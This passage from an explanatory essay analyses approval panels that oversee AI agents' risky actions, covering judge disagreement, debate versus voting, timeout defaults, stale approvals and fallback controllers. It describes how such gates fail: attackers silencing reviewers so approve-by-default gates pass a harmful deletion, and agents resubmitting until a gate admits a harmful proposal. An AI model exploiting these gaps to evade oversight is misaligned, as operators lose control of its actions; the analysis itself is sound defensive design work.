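Most groups that had not agreed by round 30 were stuck. Agents surrounded by neighbours of their own colour had no reason to change, so following the local majority preserved the division. Jones and colleagues also found that games with fewer "stubborn" moves, where an agent goes against most of its neighbours, were more likely to end in agreement. Compliance therefore helps a model in this game, but it would be a flaw in a reviewer, whose job includes holding out when the others are wrong.

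Newer models do not always coordinate better. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the agents could use a shared store of notes. gpt-6-astra coordinated in 50 of 50 trials, claude-sonnet-5 in 2 of 50 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview in none of 50. The older and smaller claude-haiku-4-5 coordinated in all 40 of its valid trials. The main difference was whether the agents wrote anything to the store.

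Small models can also agree often when the question is narrow enough. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that had to divide goals among themselves, where most conflicts involved only two agents. Five of seven models agreed on more than 90% of these conflicts in the first round, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 agreed on 99%. Agreement didn't guarantee a good plan, since teams using either Llama model still took longer than a simple greedy rule.

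Group size can also prevent agreement. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that groups of models above a critical size become practically unable to coordinate on an arbitrary choice, but that the critical size grows exponentially with the models' language ability. Seven reviewers is a small group by that standard.

### Judging a fixed request

The gate only counts approvals, so the backup panel doesn't have to converge on anything. The 41.6% success rate in the number game is therefore weak evidence of how often such a panel would reach its threshold. Disagreement still affects the panel through split votes, changed verdicts, abstentions and requests for amendment.

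*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the backup panel. Seven language models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct, without seeing one another's verdicts. Extensive tests established the right answers. The models were unanimous on 25% of the programs and split four to three on 98, or 16%. The majority was right on 65.3% of those splits and on 85.5% of the rest. A gate that required five approvals would have refused all 98, almost certainly including many correct programs.

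Stronger models also disagree. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three of them gave pass-or-fail verdicts on the same items. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.1% of the items, and the pass rates imply that Claude passed and Gemini failed nearly all of these. They therefore disagreed mostly because Gemini was consistently stricter. Replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one may change how often the panel refuses, even if the threshold stays at five.

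A single reviewer may also reach different verdicts on the same material. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a language-model judge on identical material, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, although the total score moved by only about one point. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 runs, on average, for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. So a refusal by four votes to three may be partly due to chance, and an agent that can resubmit the same request gets another chance at approval each time.

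AI reviewers abstain less often than they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked models whether a body of evidence supported or refuted a claim, and also let them answer that the evidence conflicted. They often picked a side even when it did conflict. In 27 such cases, a panel of three judges took a side. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. On the backup panel, such a judge might be the only reviewer to notice that the log contradicts the directory's name, and a count of approvals alone would not show that.

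In Shu's experiment, verdicts also went missing more often on programs that had closely divided the panel. Every judge gave a readable verdict the first time, but when the judges reconsidered after seeing one another's views, at least one produced an unreadable answer on 277 of the 600 programs. The panel had originally split four to three on 31.1% of these programs, against 3.7% of the others. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 cases, so this may be largely one model's weakness. Even so, an operator should not assume that votes go missing equally often on easy and contested requests.

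A reviewer may also answer "approve, if you move the files instead of deleting them". If the gate lets the panel negotiate changes, seven reviewers may want seven different versions, and the panel faces the same problem as the agents choosing a number. It is simpler to count the answer as a rejection with a reason. The agent can then submit the amended action as a new request, so the reviewers again have one fixed proposal to judge.

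### Should the reviewers discuss the request?

Letting reviewers discuss a split vote, such as four to three, may produce much more agreement but little extra accuracy. Experiments on "multi-agent debate", in which models read one another's answers and revise their own, suggest this pattern.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five models with a majority vote among five independent answers on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single model 72.1%. The vote's advantage over debate came entirely from the arithmetic benchmark, since both averaged about 73% on the other six. With Llama 3.1-8B, the vote averaged 72.4%, the best form of debate 69.9% and a single model 62.0%. Most of the benefit usually credited to debate therefore comes from asking several models.

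Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of debate. Suppose a reviewer's opinion is a tally of six points for "approve" and four for "reject", so that it approves with probability 0.6. It reads five answers from colleagues with the same tally and adds a point to the matching side for each. On average, three of the five approve, so the tally becomes nine to six and the probability is still 0.6. In general, if a of the A points favour approval and the reviewer reads n answers from such colleagues, the expected new probability is (a + na/A) / (A + n), which equals a/A. One reviewer's opinion may drift either way, but the average change is zero, which makes the process a martingale.

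The model assumes that a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Debate should help if the better argument tends to win, and Choi and colleagues did get better results when they gave correct answers more influence.

Two other studies are more favourable to discussion. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared voting rules with consensus rules, which made three models talk until enough of them agreed. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, although nearly all of that came from two of the three test sets. Consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. It was also better at recognising questions that the given text could not answer, especially when all three models had to agree. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) reports the same advantage for consensus. Such questions resemble the panel's situation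 when the evidence does not support a deletion.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared consensus with voting on yes-or-no questions about whether a statute supports a statement. With Qwen3-30B, consensus scored 88.5% and voting 84.8%. With the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, consensus scored 64.5% and voting 68.5%, both below the 71.9% that a single copy scored by answering alone. This may mean that stronger models argue more usefully, but each test set had only about 70 to 110 questions, and the best overall score, 90.0%, came from asking Qwen3-32B three times independently and taking the majority. In both this study and that of Kaesberg and colleagues, the models also talked before they voted, so the comparisons of consensus with voting do not show how discussion compares with fully independent votes.

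Kaesberg and colleagues also found that 59% of discussions ended without a decision under approval voting, where each model may vote for as many answers as it likes. The models often voted for every answer, which produced a tie. If reviewers with the same habit judged one request at a time, they would quickly and unanimously approve each one instead of deadlocking.

Discussion can also make mistakes harder to spot. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate among three models with the same number of rounds of solitary reconsideration. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models they tested, with no clear gain for the third. But the debaters were all wrong together 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than the models that reconsidered alone. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that had started out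 divided were unanimous, against about 36% of those that had not communicated. Depending on the model, roughly half to two thirds of the changed answers could already be predicted before the model had written any new reasoning. (The question of how much independent evidence such a group provides belongs with shared errors, discussed later.)

In Shu's panel, one round of discussion raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2% on the 291 programs with readable verdicts throughout, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. The 291 programs were the easier ones, since contested programs dropped out more often. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing anyone else's verdict produced about 80% of the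 rise in unanimity.

On questions of opinion, models may rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave 50 political and social questions to small committees, some of which consisted entirely of GPT-5.6 models. In 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, a member's final choice matched its first. Members reported strong agreement in at least 70.7% of replies when told to take a friendly tone, but in at most 19.3% when told to take a hostile one. The contrast with Shu's judges could come from the models or from the type of question, since neither study varied both. But if reviewers agree on the facts of the backup request and differ over how much risk is acceptable, more discussion may change what they say without changing how they vote.

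If the operator wants both discussion and an outside check, the check should come first. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test of the program. When the votes were blind, this changed the majority decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, involving two programs, and every change was a correction. After one round of discussion it changed nothing, because one vote can reverse the decision of a seven-judge panel only when the split is four to three. Asking another model to overrule the panel after a debate is risky. Shu reports that in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a language model that read the whole debate was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overturned the majority. For the backup request, the gate should record the seven blind verdicts and run any test restore before it shows the reviewers one another's answers or asks them to think again.

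## What guarantees survive a deadline?

Ten minutes after the backup request, the gate has four approvals, one rejection and two missing verdicts. It must now act with no information about why two reviewers haven't responded. Rejecting the request by default may block a routine clean-up, while approving it by default may destroy the last restore point.

### Dead or slow?

At the deadline, the gate can't tell whether a missing reviewer has crashed or is healthy but will take eleven minutes to deliver its verdict, because it has received the same messages in both cases. Any timeout rule that treats the reviewer as dead in one case therefore does so in the other. A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem, since a verdict could always take longer to arrive, and a gate with no timeout would wait forever for a crashed reviewer.

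Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked how reliable such guesses need to be. Their failure detector gives each process a list of processes suspected of having crashed, and can later remove processes from that list. Completeness requires every working process to eventually suspect every crashed process permanently. Accuracy limits wrong suspicions. A detector can trivially achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

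Under partial synchrony, a simple method achieves both in the long run. Each reviewer regularly sends an "I am alive" message. If the message is late, the gate suspects the reviewer. If the message then arrives, the gate withdraws the suspicion and allows that reviewer more time in future. After a finite number of mistakes, the allowance exceeds the true bound on delay and the wrong suspicions stop, although the gate cannot detect when this has happened.

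Consensus needs even less accuracy. Chandra and Toueg showed that it can be reached if a majority of processes work, the detector is complete, and, from some moment on, no process suspects one particular working process. With seven reviewers, at least four must be working.

An oversight panel gets less from this method than a group of servers would. The deadline caps the allowance, so a gate with a ten-minute deadline must act after ten minutes even if its records show that a reviewer sometimes needs fifteen. A reviewer can also show signs of life without getting any closer to a verdict. A model can be stuck in a tool call on a healthy server, and a person can be logged in without having opened the request. Chandra and Toueg's detectors cover only crashes, so they would miss a Byzantine reviewer that sends every sign of life on time but withholds its vote.

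### Algorithms that forgive wrong suspicions

In one of Chandra and Toueg's consensus algorithms, the processes take turns as coordinator. The coordinator proposes a value, and each of the others either accepts it or stops waiting because it suspects the coordinator has crashed. A majority must accept the value for it to be decided. If the suspicion was wrong, the round may fail, but the next coordinator must ask a majority what they last accepted, much as a new leader does in Paxos. A wrong suspicion can therefore delay the decision but cannot produce two different decisions.

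*Indulgent Algorithms* (Guerraoui, 2000) calls algorithms of this kind indulgent because they tolerate the errors of their failure detectors. They stay safe however often the detectors are wrong, and need more accurate detection only to finish.

An indulgent consensus algorithm needs a majority of the reviewers to be working. Suppose seven reviewers had to reach a decision even if four of them crashed. Any three would then have to be able to decide alone. If the network separated two groups of three, each group could suspect that everyone else had crashed, and one might approve the deletion while the other rejected it. An indulgent algorithm also needs one more round of messages in the worst case, with f + 2 rounds under partial synchrony, as given earlier, compared with f + 1 when every delay has a known limit.

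A single wrong suspicion can break some rules. For example, a gate that follows strict atomic commitment breaks its rule if it aborts because a message is slow.

The same idea applies to a single gate with a ten-minute deadline. When time runs out, the gate has to assume something about the reviewers who have not responded, and that assumption may be wrong. The gate's default is indulgent if a wrong assumption can delay or block a good action but can never let a harmful one run.

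### Four default actions

At the deadline, the gate can refuse the request, hold it open, approve it, or approve it only if nobody has objected. The last option replaces the deadline with a window for objections. To compare the four, let w be the number of reviewers who are wrong about a request, through error or malice, and let s be the number who would judge it correctly but are too slow or never answer. The remaining 7 − w − s reviewers answer correctly and on time. A wrong reviewer approves harmful requests and either rejects acceptable ones or abstains on them.

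The simplest rule is to refuse any action that doesn't have five approvals by the deadline. A harmful action then runs only if at least five reviewers are wrong, regardless of how many are slow. An acceptable action needs five correct approvals in time, so at most two reviewers can be wrong or slow (w + s ≤ 2).

Holding uses the same count without the time limit. An acceptable request that is held can still be approved after an outage without any action by the agent, whereas a refused request must be submitted again. But the gate may hold a request indefinitely if too many reviewers are dead or undecided.

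If the gate approves at the deadline, it needs a rule for how many rejections block an action. The natural choice is three, since three rejections make five approvals out of seven impossible. A harmful action is then blocked only if at least three correct rejections arrive in time, which is guaranteed when w + s is at most 4. Under the rule "approve unless anyone objects", one correct rejection blocks a harmful action, but a single mistaken or malicious reviewer can also block a good one.

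| Default action | No false approval if | Acceptable action approved if | If all seven verdicts are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | w ≤ 4 | w + s ≤ 2 | Refused |
| Hold | w ≤ 4, and earlier approvals still apply | Five approvals eventually arrive | Undecided |
| Approve unless three have rejected | w + s ≤ 4 | w ≤ 2 | Runs |
| Approve unless anyone objects in the window | w + s ≤ 6 | w = 0, or the gate can dismiss bad objections | Runs |

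Refusing and approving at the deadline have the same limits, 4 for safety and 2 for progress, but the s slow reviewers count toward the progress limit under refusal and the safety limit under approval. The same holds for any threshold q out of N, with N − q + 1 rejections needed to block. Refusal at the deadline is safe if w ≤ q − 1 and makes progress if w + s ≤ N − q. Approval at the deadline is safe only if w + s ≤ q − 1 and makes progress if w ≤ N − q.

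If reviewers' verdicts stay the same, delay can only remove some of them from the gate's count at the deadline. A gate that needs approvals to act cannot approve more requests when votes are missing, so any request it approves would also have passed if every vote had arrived on time. A gate that acts unless it receives enough rejections can approve more, because the missing votes may be the ones that would have stopped a request.

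For example, suppose the deletion is harmful and two reviewers approve it because they misread the word "active". The other five would reject it, but three of them depend on a model provider that is down for an hour. A gate that refuses by default receives only two approvals, so it refuses. A gate that approves unless three reviewers reject receives only two rejections, so it approves and the restore points are deleted. Without the outage, five rejections would have blocked the deletion. An attacker who cannot forge a single approval may therefore get the deletion through by overloading the reviewers' servers.

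Even a gate that refuses by default can lose this protection if some reviewers have a veto, because a veto works only if it arrives before the gate acts. If five approvals arrive in the first minute and the gate acts at once, a backup specialist's veto in the second minute comes too late to stop the action. The approval rule that He and Yu define avoids this by requiring a valid signed vote from every reviewer selected for the request. As written, though, it lets one silent reviewer block an action that the other six have approved. A less demanding rule would wait only for the reviewers who hold a veto.

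This means only that late votes cannot turn refusal into approval. Refusal can still cause harm, since a full disk can stop the database.

### Approval unless someone objects

Optimistic rollups are the best-known systems that approve unless challenged. A rollup processes transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and then posts a claim about the resulting balances. The blockchain accepts the claim without recomputing the balances if nobody challenges it within a fixed window, typically about a week. Users withdrawing money through the rollup's standard route must wait until the window closes.

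*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) describes an early design of this kind. A set of managers follows the computation. If all of them sign a claim, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, any manager can post a claim with a deposit, and another can challenge it by posting its own deposit. The two sides then repeatedly halve the part of the computation they disagree about. About thirty halvings reduce a billion steps to one, which the blockchain can check itself. The loser forfeits its deposit. One honest manager who watches and can respond is enough to defeat a false claim.

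That guarantee matches the last row of the table, where safety requires only one correct and timely objection. It is attractive for a panel because safety would hold even if six of the seven reviewers were wrong or absent. But rollups rely on several conditions that a panel would have to reproduce.

A challenge must be able to reach the blockchain before the window closes. Honest challengers may be offline, and an attacker may try to block their messages, which is a major reason for allowing a week. Arbitrum has also measured its window in Ethereum blocks, so the countdown stops if the blockchain stops, whereas a ten-minute window measured by an ordinary clock keeps running while the network is down.

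The chance of losing every objection depends heavily on whether delays have a shared cause. Suppose seven reviewers would all object to the deletion, and each independently misses one window in ten. All seven would miss the same window only once in ten million. But if a broken link cuts the gate off from all of them during one window in a hundred, a harmful request has at least a 1% chance of getting through, and adding reviewers would not reduce this risk.

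The gate could start the clock only after, say, three reviewers have confirmed that they opened the request. If the link is already broken, the clock never starts. But progress then depends on receiving three messages, so the gate is in effect holding the request again. Confirmation that reviewers opened a request also doesn't show that they checked it. Blockchain researchers describe a related problem, the verifier's dilemma, in which checking takes effort but rarely finds anything because almost every claim is correct.

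Rollups can also settle disputes mechanically. A challenger whose challenge fails loses its deposit and cannot block a correct claim for good, although disputes still take time. Arbitrum's later BoLD protocol limits how long malicious challengers can delay a claim. A panel cannot mechanically settle an objection like "these files look important". Either every such objection blocks the request, and one bad reviewer can stop all maintenance, or somebody has to judge the objection, which creates another approval problem. A panel can avoid this choice only when the objection makes a claim the gate can test, such as "the other snapshot does not restore".

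Finally, a rollup delays the irreversible step until the window has closed. A backup system could do the same by quarantining the files and erasing them later. If the gate deleted them first and invited objections afterwards, the objections would come too late to save them. But quarantined files on the same volume still take up space, so the company would have to move them to another volume or accept a delay before the agent got the space it asked for.

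### When an approval goes out of date

A verdict can be late, but it can also be right when a reviewer gives it and wrong by the time the action runs. For example, a reviewer might approve deleting snapshot A because snapshot B is sound, and B might fail two minutes later, before the deletion runs. The approval is still genuine and its signature is still valid, but the reason for it no longer holds.

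Holding a request open makes this worse. Suppose two reviewers approve on Monday, two on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the set of good snapshots keeps changing. The gate counts five approvals, although the five reviewers may never all have supported the deletion at the same time and on the same evidence.

The design by He and Yu uses a state counter, which they call an epoch. Every signed vote carries the epoch's number and digital fingerprints of the request and the evidence. The gate accepts the votes only if they all carry the same identifiers and the epoch is still current. It also recomputes which reviewers should have voted. These checks stop an attacker from attaching an old approval to a new request or using one after the situation has changed.

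Checking requests against one global epoch slows progress. If reviewers assess two requests in parallel, the first to run changes the epoch, so the second fails the check and must go through review again, even if it concerns an unrelated database.

If changes occur at random, on average once every T seconds, and collecting the votes takes t seconds, the chance that the epoch stays the same in the meantime is e^(−t/T). He and Yu's prototype took a median of 4.12 seconds for high-risk requests. With one change a minute, an approval would remain valid about 93% of the time. With one change a second, it would remain valid only 1.6% of the time, so a request would need about 62 attempts on average. If a person took ten minutes to answer and the system changed once a minute, about one approval in 22,000 would remain valid.

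Using separate epochs for separate resources reduces this loss, as long as snapshots A and B still share an epoch. But an epoch tracks only changes made through the control system, so a disk error could ruin B without advancing the epoch. To catch such an error, the gate has to test B again just before it deletes A.

An expiry time on approvals offers partial protection. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that issues a permit for an approved action, and the permit may have a validity period. If the permit expires before the action is executed, the gate must evaluate the action again. An operator can also revoke a permit before it is used, but revocation has the same weakness as approval by default, because it protects the files only if a message arrives in time. Expiry works without a message, though it requires a sufficiently accurate clock.

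A smaller safety margin requires a more accurate clock. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, suggest treating a timestamp as a range, from t − ε to t + ε, to allow for clock error. If a permit lasts until 03:10:00 and the clock may be two seconds slow, the component that deletes the files should stop accepting the permit at 03:09:58.

If the check runs shortly before the deletion, something can still change in between. The safest arrangement is to check and delete in one indivisible operation, such as "delete snapshot A only if the set of good snapshots is still at version 41". Deleting thousands of files one by one can't be a single operation, so the gate would also need to lock the relevant snapshots until the deletion finishes.

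The panel also needs a rule for late verdicts. A fifth approval that arrives after a refusal should not reopen the request, because the agent may already have freed the space another way. A late rejection is worth recording and should trigger a new check if the deletion has not started.

### Timeout rules in recent agent architectures

None of the recent designs discussed here approves by default when an answer is missing. Some refuse, others hold, and several leave that choice open.

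Faramesh permits, defers or denies every proposed action. Fatmi says in one place that a timeout leads to denial or deferral, and in another that it leads to denial. The gate may also either deny or defer an action when it has several copies and too few of them can communicate. Both outcomes keep harmful actions from running by default, but an agent needs to know which one applies, because it can look for another way to free space after a denial, while the original deletion may still happen after a deferral.

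In Fatmi's tests on a single machine, all 200 trials with a timeout or an activated kill switch ended in denial or deferral. This is evidence that the prototype follows its rule, but it is little evidence about failures across a real network. The paper's liveness guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. It requires every action to receive a decision eventually, but deferral counts as a decision, so a gate that deferred every request forever would satisfy it.

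Faramesh handles late human approval more carefully. It records the approval as part of the system state, and the gate then evaluates the action again under the current rules. If another rule now forbids the deletion, the approval alone cannot make it run.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers "allow", "deny" and "approve", where "approve" means that a person still has to approve the action. The system denies any action that no policy covers, but this rule does not apply when a reviewer fails to respond. If an approval request times out, the architecture permits either termination or holding, and each organisation chooses between them. An earlier version of the workflow in the same paper has branches for approval and rejection but none for a timeout. Raghav and colleagues acknowledge that production systems will need explicit rules for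 failures of their governance components.

The workflow also goes straight from approval to execution, with no explicit step for re-evaluating the action. This could be dangerous when actions are held. A person might approve a deletion on Thursday based on evidence from Monday, and if the situation had changed since then, the deletion would still proceed unless some other policy prevented it.

Sharma and Shah treat an unavailable person as a failure that policy must handle with a timeout, another approver, a safe fallback or termination. A timeout only sets when to stop waiting, so an operator must still specify what happens next. An escalated action may remain open while it waits for a person. Their rule for a broken connection is firmer. If the component that makes decisions is unreachable, the components that carry out actions must not treat this as permission to proceed.

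However, the Agent Operating System is less strict about outdated approvals than He and Yu's design. A plan that changes after authorisation "may require policy re-evaluation", and a change in the agent's stored memory may also prompt one. If the agent's memory first lists snapshot B as sound and later as corrupt, an implementation could follow this wording and still delete snapshot A under the original approval.

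## When is refusing the dangerous choice?

When answers are missing, these architectures refuse or wait, which makes sense if a wrong approval does far more damage than a delay. Mazières makes the strongest case for this in defending the payment network Stellar. Double spending could leave the issuer of a digital currency facing claims for more money than it issued, while a halt only delays payments that would take days through ordinary banks anyway. A halt is also fairly easy to end, because each node's administrator can stop waiting for a failed node without getting the whole network to agree.

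The backup request often looks similar, because the panel can still approve a refused clean-up tomorrow.

However, the argument for refusing assumes that there is a safe state to stop in, that the system is already in it, and that waiting does little harm. The Stellar payment network meets all three conditions, since it keeps its record of settled payments when it halts. An AI agent's request may meet none of them. In He and Yu's design, a failed request leaves the infrastructure unchanged, but this covers only changes that pass through the gate. A disk can keep filling, or an intruder can keep copying files, while the panel waits.

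### Comparing the two harms

Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, given everything the gate knows at the deadline. Let H be the harm if a harmful action runs, and D the cost of delay if the gate blocks a good one. The expected loss is pH from approving and (1 − p)D from refusing, so refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D / (D + H).

If H is 99 times D, for example, the gate should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

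D depends on how long the refusal will delay the action. It includes only future delay, because the gate's decision can't change the harm an outage has already done.

The first case is the backups, and the figures here are invented. Suppose losing the database would cost $20 million, and there is a 1% chance that the company will need the restore points before somebody makes new ones. H is then $200,000. If the disk has room until morning, when an engineer can look at it, D might be $20. If the disk fills up before then and the database stops, D grows by perhaps $50,000 an hour.

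Suppose an agent detects what looks like an intruder copying customer records and asks to disconnect the server. Disconnecting it over a false alarm would interrupt customers' service needlessly, at a cost of perhaps $10,000, but if the intruder is real, each minute of delay might cost $5,000.

| Request | Effect of refusing | H | D | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete backups | Files stay until morning | $200,000 | $20 | 0.01% |
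| Delete backups | Database down for one hour | $200,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| Delete backups | Database down for four hours | $200,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Disconnect server | Intruder has one more minute | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33% |
| Disconnect server | Intruder has ten more minutes | $10,000 | $50,000 | 83% |

Rather than wait ten minutes, the gate should disconnect the server even if the alarm is probably false. The ten-minute deadline that suits the backups is therefore far too long here. Waiting for seven model reviewers that answer in about four seconds, as in He and Yu's prototype, would add only about $340 to the damage. Waiting 12 minutes for a person, the median that He and Yu assume for human review, would add $60,000.

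The intruder may also be able to stop the reviewers' messages. Under refusal by default, silencing the panel keeps the compromised server online.

In He and Yu's scheme, each request gets a consequence score that determines how many reviewers it needs and how much approval. The score rises with the amount of infrastructure affected, the privileges involved, how sensitive the data is, gaps in the evidence and how irreversible the action is (raw file deletion gets the maximum irreversibility rating, 1.0). It doesn't account for the harm that waiting could do. Disconnecting an important server could therefore need a large panel and a high level of approval even during an attack, although He and Yu accept that emergencies may require a human override.

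When waiting is almost free, even an approval may not be enough evidence to proceed. He and Yu's prototype approved 0.3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3.1% of safe ones. If one request in ten were unsafe, about one approved request in 2,900 (0.03%) would be harmful. That is above the 0.01% limit in the first row, so the company should wait for a test restore. The formula doesn't provide a reliable p, and an operator may want to be more cautious than it suggests if H would bankrupt the company, but it does show that no default is right for every request.

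### Stopped halfway

A refusal in the middle of an operation can be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts to a new database and asks the panel for approval before each step. It moves half the accounts, and then the next request times out. If the website can read only one database at a time, half the customers cannot log in.

Databases normally avoid this by running a transaction completely or not at all, but a long transaction can block other users for hours. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, T1, T2, …, Tn, and giving each a compensating transaction, C1, C2, …, Cn. Either all the steps run, or the system stops after some step j and runs the compensations in reverse order: T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

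A compensation undoes the effect of a step without necessarily restoring the old data. If a step reserved an airline seat, its compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the earlier number would erase any bookings other customers had made since.

The panel has to approve these compensations before the first step begins, since a panel that stops responding after step three cannot approve undoing the first three steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem take a similar precaution against crashes by having the first transaction store the code for all the later ones, including the compensations. A compensation can still fail because of a bug, which leaves the system unable to finish or go back. For this case, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing alternative code or asking a programmer to repair the bug. Some steps, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation.

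The panel could instead approve the whole migration as one request. Collecting separate votes for every step in advance would not work under He and Yu's design, because the first step would advance the state counter and void the votes for the second. A single approval avoids this but may have to cover several hours of changing conditions, so the gate should run a test between steps, such as checking that both databases hold the same number of accounts. It should be set in advance to either go back or try again if the test fails. Trying again works only if every remaining step will eventually succeed.

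It is even better to order the steps so that the operation can stop safely at almost any point. The agent can copy every account while the old database stays in service, then check the copy, switch the website over, and delete the old database last. Garcia-Molina and Salem apply the same idea to a bank transfer. If the program keeps track of the withdrawn money only in its own memory, the money is missing from the books until the deposit. In their solution, the program records the money in the database as funds in transit, so the books balance at every step.

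Some AI agent designs have adopted compensation. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system generates compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. But this is still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### A simple controller in reserve

Sometimes neither stopping nor going back is safe, and something has to stay in control. An aircraft can't pause in mid-air while its computers resolve a disagreement. The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, handles this by pairing an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one.

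Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, remove or alter them. When that program finishes, a verified component checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order or late, a slow, verified program sorts it instead. The result is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

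For a physical system, it may be impossible to check whether a command is the best one, so Simplex checks only whether the command would keep the system stable. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Otherwise, the secondary controller might take over too late.

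Mehmood (2021) notes that both the safe controller and the module that decides when to switch to it must be trustworthy. Sha also requires that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time. A panel's fallback does not meet these requirements if it needs the same overloaded model provider as the reviewers.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend this approach to proposers such as language models. Their gate admits an action only if the fallback will still work afterwards, and the proposer must have no way around the gate. They also show that a refusal protects less if the proposer can try again. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of harmful proposals, and its errors are independent. An agent that makes ten harmful proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least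 one through, and with fifty the chance is 92%. Wan and colleagues therefore limit the risk that the list of actions the gate would accept includes even one harmful action, rather than the risk for each proposal separately. A panel that cannot do this should at least limit resubmissions.

### Stopping in traffic

Self-driving cars also need a fallback, which is usually to stop. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is the least risky state available, not necessarily a safe one. It varies with the circumstances. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a British standards entry, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt at once.

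*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused harm. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in one neighbourhood and obstructed its narrow streets. Similarly, an outage at one model provider could make every panel that depends on it refuse at once, and together those refusals could cause harm even if each would be harmless alone.

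A blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes separating the condition a car can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors of an otherwise working car, stopping in its lane may be the best the car can do. But people should expect it to reach the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. Without this distinction, a car would meet the standard by stopping anywhere. Likewise, if a panel times out during a real intrusion, the operator should record the refusal as a failure of the panel, even if the gate had no better option.

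Cars also need a way to resume driving after a stop. Kröger and Brettin report that EU rules allow this only after a check that the cause of the stop is gone, but that regulations and standards lack detailed procedures. A panel that refuses by default needs to specify who can reopen the request and what must have changed.

### Which AI actions have a tested alternative?

A panel's equivalent of the simple controller would be an action that engineers have tested in advance and that works without the reviewers. If a disk is filling up, a script could add storage. If a new software release fails, the previous version may still work. If an intruder appears, a rehearsed procedure could cut one server's outgoing traffic. None of these does everything the agent proposed, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a safe controller doesn't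 need to match the advanced one. It only has to maintain or recover safety under the conditions for which it was verified.

Many requests have no such alternative. If an agent asks to warn customers that a product may be contaminated, approving a false warning could ruin the supplier, while refusing a true one could make people ill. No test written in advance can settle which is worse. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the use of Simplex for language-model agents "non-trivial", because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and erratic behaviour rather than broken hardware. Engineers can calculate when an aircraft will become unstable, but they have no comparable way to calculate when a plan is based on a misunderstanding.

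*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often an agent's actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, of which 62% only read information. Of the other 203, they placed 115 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. These are draft labels, and a reviewer working mostly from AI suggestions gave the same label in only 75 of 148 cases.

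### Splitting an action in two

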